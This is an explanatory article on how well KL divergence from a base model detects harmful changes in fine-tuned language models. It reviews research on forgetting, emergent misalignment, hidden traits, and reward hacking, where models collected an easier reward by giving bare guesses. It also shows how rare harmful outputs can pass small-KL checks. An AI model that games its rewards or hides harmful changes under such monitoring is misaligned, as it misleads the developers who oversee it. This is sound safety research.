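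The team then inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers, which gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of base choices into the trained model's answers brought accuracy down to the base level. Suppose that 2% of the positions in a 5,000-token answer contribute 0.2 nats of KL each and the rest contribute none. The average is 0.004 nats per token, but the total is 20 nats, and exp(20) is about 500 million. For models that write long chains of reasoning, the whole-output alarms will probably go off after almost any successful training run.

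The choice of prompts affects measured KL as much as the length does. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with reinforcement learning, then measured its KL from the starting model. The same trained model's KL was 0.38 on the puzzles and between 0.04 and 0.05 on math, science and yes-or-no questions, a difference of at least sevenfold.

Prompts that could elicit harmful answers are the informative ones for testing safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless-looking training examples by how likely they were to weaken a model's safety behavior, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 least risky. The model trained on the riskiest examples gave harmful answers in several categories. The models trained on low-risk examples stayed very close to the original in KL on a set of harmful requests. If harmful requests make up 1% of a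 test set, a 5-nat increase in KL on them adds only 0.05 nats to the overall average.

### When a large divergence is harmless

The best evidence that KL predicts damage concerns forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, and measured how much each lost on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based only on KL, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a toy problem with images of digits and clothing, it explained 96%, while the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%.

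They also manipulated KL directly. The toy problem had many equally correct labelings, so they trained a model on the one closest in KL to the original model. It forgot even less than a model trained by reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that KL contributes to forgetting and isn't only correlated with it.

Their best predictor of forgetting was KL(base || tuned), the reverse of the order that determines sampling cost. In the toy problem the other order did almost as well, at 93%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same predictor across several models, training methods and data sets and found a correlation of only 0.52. A straight line through those results would explain about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. Both studies measured lost benchmark scores, which would not reveal a dangerous habit in a model that kept all its skills.

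KL also rises when a model changes its style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. By the formula for a single behavior, that change alone implies a KL of at least 0.29 nats. They then searched for the tokens where the two versions disagreed most, relative to how uncertain each was. Most of these involved formatting, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around an equation.

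In another of their tests, harmless and harmful changes occurred together. They studied a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to make it misbehave more broadly. Its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. An automated judge found a difference in length on 82.6% of ordinary prompts and a difference in harmful advice on 3.4%. If the original model gives such advice once in 10,000 answers, a rise to 3.4% accounts for only about 0.16 nats, less than the tables in Gemini. A developer who looked only at the total divergence could not tell which change caused it.

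Kempf and colleagues also looked for a hidden trait in a Gemma model trained to assume its user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected the assumption from 1,000 ordinary prompts. Only 57 of the prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the model's responses rarely showed it.

Limiting KL during training reduces some harms. One is emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field to misbehave in others. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers and tested it on general questions. A KL penalty cut the share of misaligned answers from 25.3% to 2.2% when the training data was legal advice, and from 19.8% to 1.6% when it was medical advice.

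The same penalty stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on this task, but accuracy stayed at 0% to 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, so the problem may be limited to unusual tasks. Kaczér and colleagues describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change." They got a lower rate of misaligned answers after legal training, 0.8%, by mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols with this method. Most of these figures come from single runs, but they suggest that distance from the base doesn't cause misalignment.

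Drift may be more useful for comparing rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on correctness plus a second reward, such as brevity. The models often ended up collecting only the easier reward, for instance by giving a bare guess instead of a solution. To choose which reward to prioritize, the researchers train briefly on each one separately and pick the one that moves the model least. This picked correctness in every setting they tested. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut moves the model a long way toward that shortcut. The rule compares runs from the same starting model, so it needs no absolute threshold. But large drift is not always a failure, since a reward for answering in French would also move a model a long way.

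### How much harm a small divergence allows

A small KL does limit how common a behavior can become. Raising a behavior to a given rate produces the least KL when the probabilities of all other outputs shrink by the same factor. The formula for the silent failure describes this case, so it also gives the highest rate the behavior can reach at any given KL.

| KL(optimized \|\| base), in nats | Highest possible rate, if 1 in 10,000 in the base | Highest possible rate, if 1 in a million in the base |
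| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 26% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

Even a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows the rarer behavior to become more than 1,000 times as common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a related limit on the average similarity of two outputs, measured from 0 to 1. This similarity can change by at most √KL, so the limit rules nothing out above 1 nat. Long outputs ordinarily total several nats, so neither limit does much to rule out large changes in them.

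These limits apply to averages over prompts, which can hide serious damage on a few of them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes this point about a common safeguard that limits the average drop in the log-probability of safe answers. If the average drop is at most 0.05 nats, 5% of the prompts can still drop by 1 nat each, which cuts the probability of the safe answer by 63%. The developer should look at the distribution of KL across prompts as well as the mean.

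Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this chance is 1/t² for large t. A model can raise the average reward by at least 10 by producing rewards above t in a share 10/t of outputs. With t = 1,000, this is 1% of outputs instead of one in a million, and the KL is 0.08 nats. With t = 1 million, it is one output in 100,000, and the KL is 0.00015 nats. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, true quality need not improve at all.

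When 99,999 out of 100,000 outputs are as good or bad as before, the main danger is that the developer mistakes a high score for progress. It becomes a safety problem if the rare remaining outputs are very harmful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that severe overoptimization also happens routinely in practice under strict KL limits, and attributes this to KL treating all deviations alike.

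Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that future rewards could have heavier tails, and add that a reward with an upper limit would prevent the problem.
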